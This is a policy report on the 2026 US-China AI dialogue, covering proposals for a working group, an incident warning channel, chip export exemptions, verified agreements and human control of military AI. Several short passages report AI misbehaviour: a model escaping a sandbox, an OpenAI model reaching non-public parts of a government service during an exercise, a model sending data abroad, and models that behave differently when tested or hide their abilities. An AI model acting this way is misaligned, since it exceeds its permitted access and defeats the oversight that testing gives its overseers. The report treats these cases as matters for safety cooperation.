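# Possible Outcomes of the US-China AI Talks: A Working Group, Chip Export Exemptions or a Verified Agreement

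## The talks so far and the three outcomes compared

In 2026 the United States and China reopened government talks on artificial intelligence (AI), two years after their only previous round. The US government calls the new talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, and the Chinese government calls them the China-US AI Dialogue. This report uses "AI dialogue". By early December the two governments had agreed to keep exchanging views and to open a line for warning each other of AI incidents, but had not agreed to limit anything either of them does with AI.

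Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping expect to meet again in mid-December in Miami, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies. After that, the talks could lead to a standing working group of officials with a hotline for warnings. They could also produce a trade in which the US lets China buy better AI chips and China promises to use them only for civilian purposes. More ambitiously, they could produce an AI agreement that lets each side check whether the other is complying. The talks could also stop, as they did in 2024.

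### From Geneva to the White House

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in a newsletter on AI safety in China, attributes an agreement later in 2024 on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons to that meeting. There was no second round, and the governments held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years.

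Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 ended the pause. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had had a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has made most of the US side's comments on the dialogue, ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the trip's three most important achievements. The purpose of the talks was less clear. Bessent wanted to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors, a fairly narrow aim. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken before the summit of a "race to the top" on safety, which could cover almost anything. The ministry's announcement did not specify what the talks would cover.

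Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about eighteen. In late July, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, was still telling reporters that China was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026). The first session took place in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said it was held during the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent used those meetings to press for the warning line, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

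Having the same teams negotiate tariffs and AI means either side can easily bring chips into the bargaining. It also makes the AI dialogue depend on good trade relations. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a tariff dispute could end the AI sessions as well.

### What the two governments wrote in September

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the day of the main talks, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The talks did leave it roughly where it was. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

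Each government then published its own list of results. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on Friday 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs followed on Saturday with *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh.

The AI clauses in the two lists match almost phrase for phrase, which suggests that the negotiators worked from a shared draft. The US clause, quoted in full in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The Chinese clause gives the same purpose with "AI" in place of "SI". Both end with a bilateral communication channel for incidents, and neither defines an incident. The Americans wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026" and the Chinese wrote "in November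 2026", so an October meeting would have satisfied only the US wording.

The larger difference is the name. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for artificial intelligence in general, and in US documents it usually just means "AI". Most other writers use it for AI that surpasses human beings, which makes it confusing in the title of a negotiation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September replacing the older term. The White House also reported that both leaders had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese list of eight items does not confirm this. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) quoted China's foreign ministry as saying, when asked, that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term. Official Chinese texts still use "AI". The label itself matters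 little, but one government had announced an agreement that the other did not put in writing, and two months later much the same thing happened over something more important.

Neither clause limits what either country may build or deploy, provides for inspections, or contains any concession on chips. For now, the US seems to want it that way. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a post after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Xi had a different emphasis, calling on the two countries to draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", according to the official Chinese account of the White House meeting (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President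 Donald J. Trump*). One could read that as a complaint about US chip controls, although Xi's remarks on AI in that account do not mention chips.

### Shenzhen, and the November session

Trump and Xi next met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent had raised expectations somewhat in a speech on 10 November, saying that the meeting would advance the AI dialogue and that the two sides expected to compare their best practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary of the dialogue included no such topics.

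Three differing accounts of what the leaders agreed on AI then appeared. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always stays under human control. The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told NBC that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", and added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a secondary report of the interview.

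Xinhua's account includes neither the guardrails nor the military understanding, so the firmer commitments rest on American statements alone. The omission does not prove that Bessent and Trump invented them, since official summaries often leave things out. Both the American and Chinese accounts include a wish for human control over AI, stated in very general terms. Trump's phrase "minimum guardrails" describes an attitude and is too vague to count as an agreement. By his own account, the leaders never discussed what it would mean.

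It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a date for one, and neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentioned one when describing the Shenzhen meeting. The governments may never have planned one. Yonhap, the South Korean news agency that wrote the Korea Times article, took "the next exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent's speech of 10 November fits that reading. If so, the second exchange of the AI dialogue was part of a single conversation that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran. That conversation lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

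### Chips and export licences

Companies train AI models in data centres, on specialised chips that do huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable, can occupy tens of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users also takes chips. A country's access to computing power, or "compute", therefore largely determines how many strong models it can train and how widely it can deploy them.

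Chips are also easier for governments to control than the other ingredients of AI, such as algorithms, which can be emailed across borders. Advanced chips have to be physically shipped, and only a handful of companies can design or manufacture the best ones.

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licences for chips. The exporter tells BIS what it wants to sell, to whom and for what use, and BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. BIS can also write a general exception into its rules, so that exporters of a certain chip to certain buyers need no individual licence. In this report, a chip export exemption means permission, by either route, to sell China chips that US rules would otherwise bar.

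As of 20 November, the H200, which Bessent called Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence. US policy was tightening. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including remote access, where a Chinese company rents computing power from chips in another country.

### Three possible outcomes

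A working group would be a standing body of officials from both governments that meets regularly but binds neither side. Alongside it, the incident channel would let one government directly warn the other of a serious problem with an AI system. Both governments have already agreed to build the channel and continue the dialogue, so this outcome mostly requires them to follow through. It is also close to what some Chinese specialists have asked for. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who does not speak for the Chinese government, considers a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and would prefer technical exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises and a way to communicate about incidents, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

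A country that joins a working group in good faith risks very little, because it chooses what to share and does not give up any chips or slow its research. If the other side stays silent about an incident or warns too late, the country loses time to prepare and may have felt safer than it was. Because members commit to so little, the group also does little to restrain them. It might help prevent a misunderstanding, but it would do nothing to stop either government from building a system that the other considers dangerous.

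The chip exemption is a different sort of bargain because the two sides would meet their obligations at different times. American companies would deliver the chips at the start. China, or the Chinese buyers, would give a civilian-use pledge that the chips will not be used for military, intelligence or weapons work, and that pledge would have to hold for as long as the chips work, probably several years. If the US government later finds that some chips have gone to a forbidden user, which is known as diversion, it can refuse further licences but cannot easily recover the chips already delivered.

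It might never find out, either, because the same chips can train a translation system or a system that picks targets, and the two jobs look alike from outside the building. An end-use check is a visit or audit to confirm that an exported item is where it should be and is being used for the promised purpose. Such checks are much better at confirming location than purpose.

China would also be taking a risk, though a more commercial one. Its companies could build their products around American chips, only for this administration or a later one to cut off the supply. Bessent has noticed "a paucity of orders" for the H200 from Chinese buyers and attributes it to their efforts to build their own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. If that explanation is right, it weakens the case for this outcome. A government that wants to stop depending on American chips will not concede much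 for permission to buy more of them, and accepting intrusive inspections would be a major concession.

Under a verified agreement, both countries would make the same kind of promise and agree on a way for each to detect whether the other breaks it. They might promise to cap the compute used to train a single model, or to test models for certain dangers before release. A country that kept to a limit while its rival secretly ignored it could fall behind in a technology that both treat as central to their economic and military strength, and might not be able to catch up. Neither side could therefore sensibly rely on a promise alone. Each would want to know where the other's large data centres are, how many chips they hold and something about what those chips are doing. Agreed inspections would supply part of this information, and the rest would have to come from national technical means, the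 satellites and other intelligence tools that a state can use without the other side's help.

People in both countries dislike where this leads. Kratsios has rejected anything that looks like a "globalist scheme of control". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, another Chinese specialist in the newsletter article, favours exchanges on incident reporting and model evaluation methods but insists on reciprocity. Cai warns that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into compliance rules that the United States had written alone. Cai's objection is easier to meet, because negotiators could in principle write the rules together, whereas Kratsios objects to having international rules at all.

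Of the three outcomes, the chip exemption arguably requires the most trust, because the stakes are considerable and the available checks are weak. The working group needs little trust because little is at stake. The verified agreement has by far the highest stakes, but it is meant to replace trust with checking, which requires each country to accept scrutiny. People often rank the verified agreement as requiring the most trust and the working group the least, which seems wrong, or at least too simple.

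| Outcome | What each side promises | What each side reveals | How cheating would be noticed | What the other side loses if cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group and incident channel | To keep meeting, and to warn the other of serious AI incidents | Whatever it chooses to, such as testing methods or the fact that an incident has occurred | Everyone sees a missed meeting. A withheld warning comes out only through intelligence, the press or the damage itself | Time to respond, and some misplaced confidence |
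| Chip export exemption for civilian-use pledges | US: to allow sales it would otherwise bar. China: to keep the chips out of military, intelligence and weapons work | China: who holds the chips and, if it accepts end-use checks, where they are and part of what they do. US: very little | A halt to sales is obvious at once. Audits, visits or intelligence may catch diversion; misuse inside an approved data centre may never show | US: hardware it cannot take back, working for a rival's military. China: a supply its companies have come to rely on |
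| Verified agreement | To stay within shared limits or rules on AI, and to accept agreed checks | A great deal: large data centres, chip numbers and something of what the chips are computing | Through the agreed checks, with national technical means behind them | Ground in frontier AI that may be hard to win back |
| Talks lapse | Nothing | Nothing on purpose | There is no promise to break. Each side watches the other with its own intelligence | Nothing through cheating, though both lose a way to explain an accident before the other takes it for an attack |

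The outcomes can overlap. A working group is the obvious place to negotiate chip export exemptions or a verified agreement, and the US government could offer chips in exchange for inspections that China would otherwise refuse. A chip deal could also go ahead through the trade talks while the AI dialogue died out.

The talks could lapse without anyone deciding to end them. The September texts schedule only one further exchange, for November. After that, neither government has a published date to meet, whether or not November brings a proper session.

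## A working group and a warning channel for AI incidents

So far, officials from the trade talks have run the AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads for the United States, according to two people briefed on the plans who spoke to Reuters (*US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng sat opposite Bessent in September, but it is less clear who would run the Chinese side of a working group from month to month. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) mentions a rumour from the summer that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body.

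The Treasury is an unusual department to handle AI policy. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Bessent has the role because Trump had already put him in charge of the trade negotiations that led to the dialogue, and because of his long-standing interest in AI. Bessent's staff is small, and the US government's main group of people who can test a frontier model works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates models under voluntary agreements with the big developers and cannot block a release. Beijing has a similar problem, with AI duties spread over many ministries and no clearly empowered body to judge the risks of frontier models. Asia Society uses the term "expertise-authority gap" for this separation between the officials who understand the models and those who can commit their governments.

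The choice of delegates seems to have hurt the Geneva meeting of 2024, though accounts differ on how. MacCarthy and Schonander write that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation turned to politics and trade. According to Asia Society, generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the channel, and it did not outlast the change of US administration because no institution with technical skill and authority over frontier models supported it. On either account, the next delegations should pair senior officials with people whose job is to test models.

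Godek and Elmgren outline a standing US-China body in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. A coordinating group would sit above subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity staff. These groups would agree on definitions, share information routinely, write the procedure for alerts and review incidents afterwards. The proposal is modelled on a forum in which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get practical benefits.

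### What the officials would talk about

Bessent described the agenda most fully in public on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, the two sides expected to compare ways to test models before release and to exchange best practices "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The third item was the incident channel. The overall aim was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

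In the same speech, Bessent described the new Board of Trade, which has a more concrete goal than the AI talks. The Board is working towards lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The AI dialogue has topics to discuss but no output that could be counted.

Testing is probably the easiest topic to fill a meeting with. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposed starting with methods for testing models for extreme risks. Shanghai AI Lab has built evaluations for such risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the US developer Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled Anthropic's. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggested more specific topics at an event in October, including how to test a model that may behave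 differently once it recognises the test, and how to build a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) that a model cannot escape.

In a good session, a Chinese evaluator might describe how a model escaped a sandbox, an American might describe a design that would have stopped it, and both might then make changes at home without signing an agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander want only this kind of exchange for now. They reject bargains in which one country adopts a safeguard only because the other does, and they would exclude chip controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models from the talks. The September talks did exclude chip controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

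Others want more from the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, would aim for agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American AI. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), argues for discussing what developers must do before they release a system. China's lead AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), assesses the security of models before deployment, but US government reviews of new models are voluntary. Bessent would find it awkward to promise much on this subject, because the Americans can describe good practice but can't say that every US developer will follow it.

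Secrecy also limits the exchange. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to need special review. Asia Society explains that publishing the threshold could expose sensitive information about US cyber operations, so American officials would be very unlikely to share it with a Chinese delegation. A test of whether a model can break into a power grid would also reveal some of the steps involved. The US nuclear weapons laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, yet Anthropic and the government are sharing the method behind the resulting safety filters with other US developers. This suggests that US and Chinese officials could probably discuss how to design a test, and perhaps the general shape of the results, without revealing the questions or scores.

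### How a warning would travel

The incident channel is more concrete than the working group, but the two governments have explained even less of it. They have not said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, as EconoTimes pointed out two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Nor have they said who may authorise an alert or what it would contain.

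Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh offer the most detailed outside design in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of further IAPS research. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or compromised, endangering life or property seriously enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. Slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's quality, do not count. They would also use other mechanisms for clearly adversarial incidents, where one government has identified another as the attacker.

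That definition is narrow, and two recent cases would probably fall outside it. In June 2026 an OpenAI model, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached records tied to individual patients. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Bessent described another case, in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Neither case called for an urgent large-scale response, but in both a model did something across a border that people in the other country would want to hear about, and the first looks a lot like a milder version of a more serious incident.

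*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different threshold. It sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and tests them on ten cases. Some kinds of event trigger an alert before anyone is harmed: a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or a developer's loss of control. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. California's law on frontier AI treats stolen weights as a critical incident only once they lead to death, injury or property damage, which would be too late for a warning channel to be of much use.

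The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI played an obvious part. They put an AI-assisted espionage operation by a state at the highest level, even though Elmgren and Koh would keep a case like that off the channel once a government had publicly blamed another. I think they are right about the politics, because a channel used for accusations would soon carry nothing else. But investigators may need weeks to work out who is responsible, and the warning has to go out in the first few hours.

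Before a government can send a warning, it has to learn of the incident, usually from a company. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends dedicated channels for Chinese developers to report incidents to the authorities. Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped inside both countries, but they favour building the international line now because good domestic systems could take too long to develop. According to one of Reuters' sources, the US has also raised the idea of asking labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. That might be quicker, but it relies on competitors reporting their own failures.

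Elmgren and Koh suggest, as one option, that the State Department and CAISI host the American end of the channel, and China's foreign ministry and the CAC the Chinese end. The diplomats would provide official standing and a place to receive messages, and CAISI and the CAC would provide specialists who can understand them. Elmgren and Koh want notices to reach those specialists without first going up through the political hierarchy. That seems optimistic for outgoing alerts, since a duty officer in either capital is unlikely to tell the rival government about a national embarrassment without first asking a superior.

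Each message would contain technical facts without assigning blame. Using the line would be voluntary. The receiver would not have to respond in any particular way, but the channel would not last long if nobody acknowledged messages.

### An invented case

Suppose a criminal gang in a third country uses AI agents to extort money from port operators. The agents run on a Chinese model that anyone can download. At 9 a.m. on a Tuesday in Beijing (8 p.m. on Monday in Washington), the agents freeze the software that schedules cranes at a large Chinese port. They then start looking for the software company's other customers, several of which are on the US west coast.

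For the first few hours, the port's engineers think the attack is ordinary ransomware. The incident is serious, but one stopped port may not need a large-scale response, and nobody yet knows that AI is involved. By one in the afternoon, specialists at the CAC have noticed that the attackers are rewriting their tools faster than people could and have begun probing American addresses, so the incident now clearly qualifies.

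Someone in Beijing has to decide whether to tell Washington. An alert would reveal that a major port is down and that a Chinese model is doing the damage. Silence would do the most harm at this point, even though waiting for clearer facts would feel prudent. If the alert goes out at once, it reaches Washington at midnight and American ports have the night to protect themselves. Without an alert, cranes in California stop, investigators find a Chinese model and traffic from Chinese servers, and the obvious first guess is an attack by the Chinese state. During a dispute over Taiwan, for example, US commanders might retaliate against China, which was itself a victim.

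Suppose Beijing does send the alert. It gives the time of the first failure, the name and version of the software, the addresses the agents use, the digital fingerprints of their files and a number to call back. It also lists what the Chinese side does not know. Beijing might leave out the exact flaw that let the agents in, since many Chinese ports would still have it and American intelligence agencies could use it, but the alert could be useful without it.

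A duty officer in Washington acknowledges the alert within minutes and passes it to CAISI and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which warns the ports. Engineers at the ports search for the fingerprints, and some find matches and disconnect the scheduling software. Washington sends back what they learned. A day later both sides send a message closing the incident. Officials review the timing at the next working group meeting and probably argue some about the first four hours.

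Suppose the CAC was wrong, and the supposed fingerprints belonged to a routine software update. If the United States acted on the warning, American ports would stop work for a night for no reason. That would be expensive and embarrassing, but both countries would recover. Repeated false alarms are more dangerous, because after the third the duty officer may let the fourth alert wait until morning. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers of use, drawing on an industry body's distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. A lower tier would let an official pass on a suspicion without asking anyone to shut down a port. For a single event, the sender should lean towards sending a warning, since an unexplained attack between two nuclear powers could do far more damage than an idle night at the docks.

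### What happened to earlier channels

The United States and the Soviet Union built a similar channel late in the Cold War. On 15 September 1987 they agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, and the two centres began work on 1 April 1988 over a dedicated fax link (Federation of American Scientists). Each government staffed its own centre as it saw fit (White House statement, Reagan Library, 1988). The first American message, a routine missile notification, went to Moscow on 6 April (*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres (NRRC) 10th Anniversary*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1998).

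Most of the messages were similarly dull, which was a strength. When the treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles took effect that June, the two sides had agreed on more than three dozen fixed formats for messages about it, according to FAS's *The New Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. Each kind of notice had its own layout and standard wording, so translation was easier and nobody had to compose a message from scratch, as the State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* explains. The two countries exchanged about 1,800 messages in 1988. By 1997 the American centre's work extended well beyond exchanges with Moscow, and FAS counts 15,000 notifications that year in support of 20 agreements.

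Officials used the system heavily, as these numbers show, but it would be very hard to establish that it prevented a war. Treaties obliged both governments to send most of those notices. An AI channel would have no such requirement, so it could sit unused until an emergency, when nobody would remember how it worked. Elmgren and Koh therefore want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep it working. Monthly test messages and short notes on incidents already in the news would probably be enough.

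China's own record with the United States is worse. In 1998 the two governments announced a secure telephone link between their presidents, according to War on the Rocks, an online journal on defence. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island in 2001. Elmgren and Koh add that China left a separate defence telephone link dormant during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and during the balloon incident of February 2023. After an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

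Faster equipment would have helped a little, since the defence link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which would be useless in the port example. But Beijing seems to treat answering the phone during a quarrel as a concession, and faster equipment would not change that. This is the incident channel's most serious weakness, because a warning would matter most during a quarrel. A written system ought to work better than a telephone, because a message reaches the duty officer's screen even when a minister would refuse a call. Civilian hosts might also help, since Beijing often cuts military contacts first. The September summit also produced a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). It would make sense to keep that military line separate from the AI incident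 channel, so that suspending one does not shut down the other.

Working groups have proved fragile too. The United States and China announced one on cybersecurity in April 2013, and it first met that July. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced criminal charges against five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and Beijing suspended the group the same day. It had still not resumed when the two countries' presidents agreed to a separate pledge on commercial hacking in September 2015. Each side accused the other of hacking, the very subject the group was meant to discuss, so a serious accusation could easily end it.

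The AI dialogue faces the same danger. American officials already accuse Chinese groups of breaking into US infrastructure and Chinese companies of copying American models, and charges over either could prompt another walkout. An agenda about criminals and malfunctioning software gives both governments less reason to leave than one about each other's hackers. According to Brown, Bessent said the September talks covered uncontrolled AI agents and people outside government using AI for cyber or biological attacks, topics that fit such an agenda.

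### Whether the talks are worth having

For the United States, the best argument for talking is that its officials learn about China. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, also quotes Chu on understanding and even exploiting Chinese vulnerabilities. That remark could also give Chinese officials a reason to share very little.

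Talks could also leak useful information. An American evaluator who explains how to catch a model hiding its abilities may help a Chinese lab build better models. Chinese developers are already close behind. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, compared with 15 percent earlier in the year, according to China Daily. Such a small gap may be a reason to guard every remaining advantage, but it also means that a Chinese model could cause nearly as much trouble as an American one. Bessent worries about powerful Chinese models "without guardrails that can be imported anywhere in the world", and better testing in China would reduce that danger. It is sensible to share methods that make models safer and hold back those that mainly make them more capable, although the two overlap and officials will sometimes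 misjudge which is which.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting cautiously with "selective sharing". The two sides would first exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. Sharing only public information would give nothing away, but it would also achieve little beyond practice in using the same terms for the same things.

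Critics could also object that the talks may be used to delay action. China might keep American officials busy with meetings while its companies catch up, or the White House might cite the dialogue whenever someone asks for regulation at home. The objection is weaker because the talks don't require either country to hold back. The United States can tighten chip controls while its officials discuss sandboxes, and it did so three days before Shenzhen. I worry more about the talks delaying regulation at home, since that could happen without bad faith from anyone. A government with a warning line may come to feel that it has dealt with AI risk, even though the line only lets it hear about accidents after they start.

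Another risk is that Beijing will demand something in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to fear roughly the same things, because then neither can credibly threaten to leave. There is some evidence that their fears overlap. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has recently warned about technology escaping control. Bessent told Brown's outlet, Axios, that Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are" and that the Kimi incident had helped change their minds. But this is an American's account of Chinese thinking, and Bessent is trying to win support for the channel, so it should carry limited weight.

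### What it would need

The warning channel needs staff on duty at all hours in both countries, with permission to send at least a preliminary notice without waiting for a minister. The governments need to agree on a short form and a list of events that always justify an alert, even before anyone is harmed. They also need to exchange routine messages often enough to keep staff familiar with the system. Specialists who can test models need to attend the working group's meetings. Once the channel exists, separating it from the trade consultations would also help. Trade officials were useful for starting the dialogue because they already met often and answered to their leaders, but they are poorly suited to interpreting technical alerts.

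None of this requires much trust, because the receiver can check much of what the sender provides. In the port example, an American engineer who receives file fingerprints from Beijing can search the port's own computers for the files. Similarly, an evaluator can try a Chinese testing method on an American model and drop it if it does not work.

Neither government can check whether the other is withholding a warning, and a technical alert cannot prove that the sender had no part in the attack. The channel therefore works best when the same criminals or runaway software would harm both countries and each wants the other to know. It helps much less when one government caused the incident and wants to hide it.

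## Promises to keep humans in control of weapons

An unverified promise falls between a working group and a verified agreement. The United States and China made one in writing about nuclear weapons in 2024. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent described a second, much broader one.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed, in more general terms, that countries should develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way. The official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, Dawn reported.

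Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never before stated that AI should not control nuclear weapons (the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). He also said that neither country had been about to give AI that control, and called the principle "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The promise therefore required almost no change, since it described what both countries were already doing.

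The promise in the joint statement also doesn't cover AI that informs decisions on nuclear use, which is where AI seems more likely to cause an accident. If an AI system misreads radar data and reports incoming missiles, a president could order a launch without breaking the promise, because a human made the decision. The Biden administration's own policy went further and called for a human "in the loop" both for informing and for executing these decisions, as Liang explains in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024).

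Even so, nuclear weapons may be the best subject for such a promise. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons might offer more room for agreement than other parts of either field. Traditional arms control is doing badly. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. But countries can promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons without giving up any warheads, and it is hard to think of a government that would want software to start a nuclear war.

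### What Bessent described after Shenzhen

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in several ways during a CNBC interview on 20 November, which AsiaOne carried. The broadest version was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which could cover a drone's choice of route. He then added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The last version covers only the launch, so a general could start an operation and leave an AI system to run it for a month.

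Chinese official texts do not confirm any of these versions. The closest wording in Xinhua's Chinese-language account is a general call, among Xi's own remarks, to "确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下" ("ensure that AI always remains under human control"). A separate paragraph on what the two leaders agreed, chiefly an action plan for a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", does not mention AI. Xinhua reported that Xi had already called for human control over AI technology at the White House in September, so the November sentence looks more like a standing position than the result of a new agreement.

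On 26 November, a reporter brought up the Shenzhen meeting and asked China's defence ministry whether China would welcome a visit by the US defence secretary. The ministry's spokesperson, Chen Xi, spoke of carrying out the leaders' "important consensus" and did not mention AI (*2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录*, 2026, the ministry's transcript). The question had not mentioned AI either, so the answer is weak evidence of the ministry's position on it.

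A leader who wants AI under human control at all times presumably includes missiles in that, but a principle broad enough to cover chatbots as well gives Washington very little to hold Beijing to. By late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

### What the words leave open

A missile strike on an air base is a "major" military action by any definition. A robot boat ramming a coastguard cutter in the South China Sea may not be, but it could start a war, and patrols meet at sea far more often than governments plan missile strikes. Cyber operations are even harder to classify. *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (The News International, September 2026) describes an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. The targeted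 government might have only minutes to work out what the other side had done. Because nobody would have fired a shot, a lawyer could argue that no major action had begun.

"Involved" is even looser. It can describe a person who chooses every target, approves targets that a machine proposes, or watches a screen and can stop the system. It also covers a commander who orders the mission and then has no further part in it.

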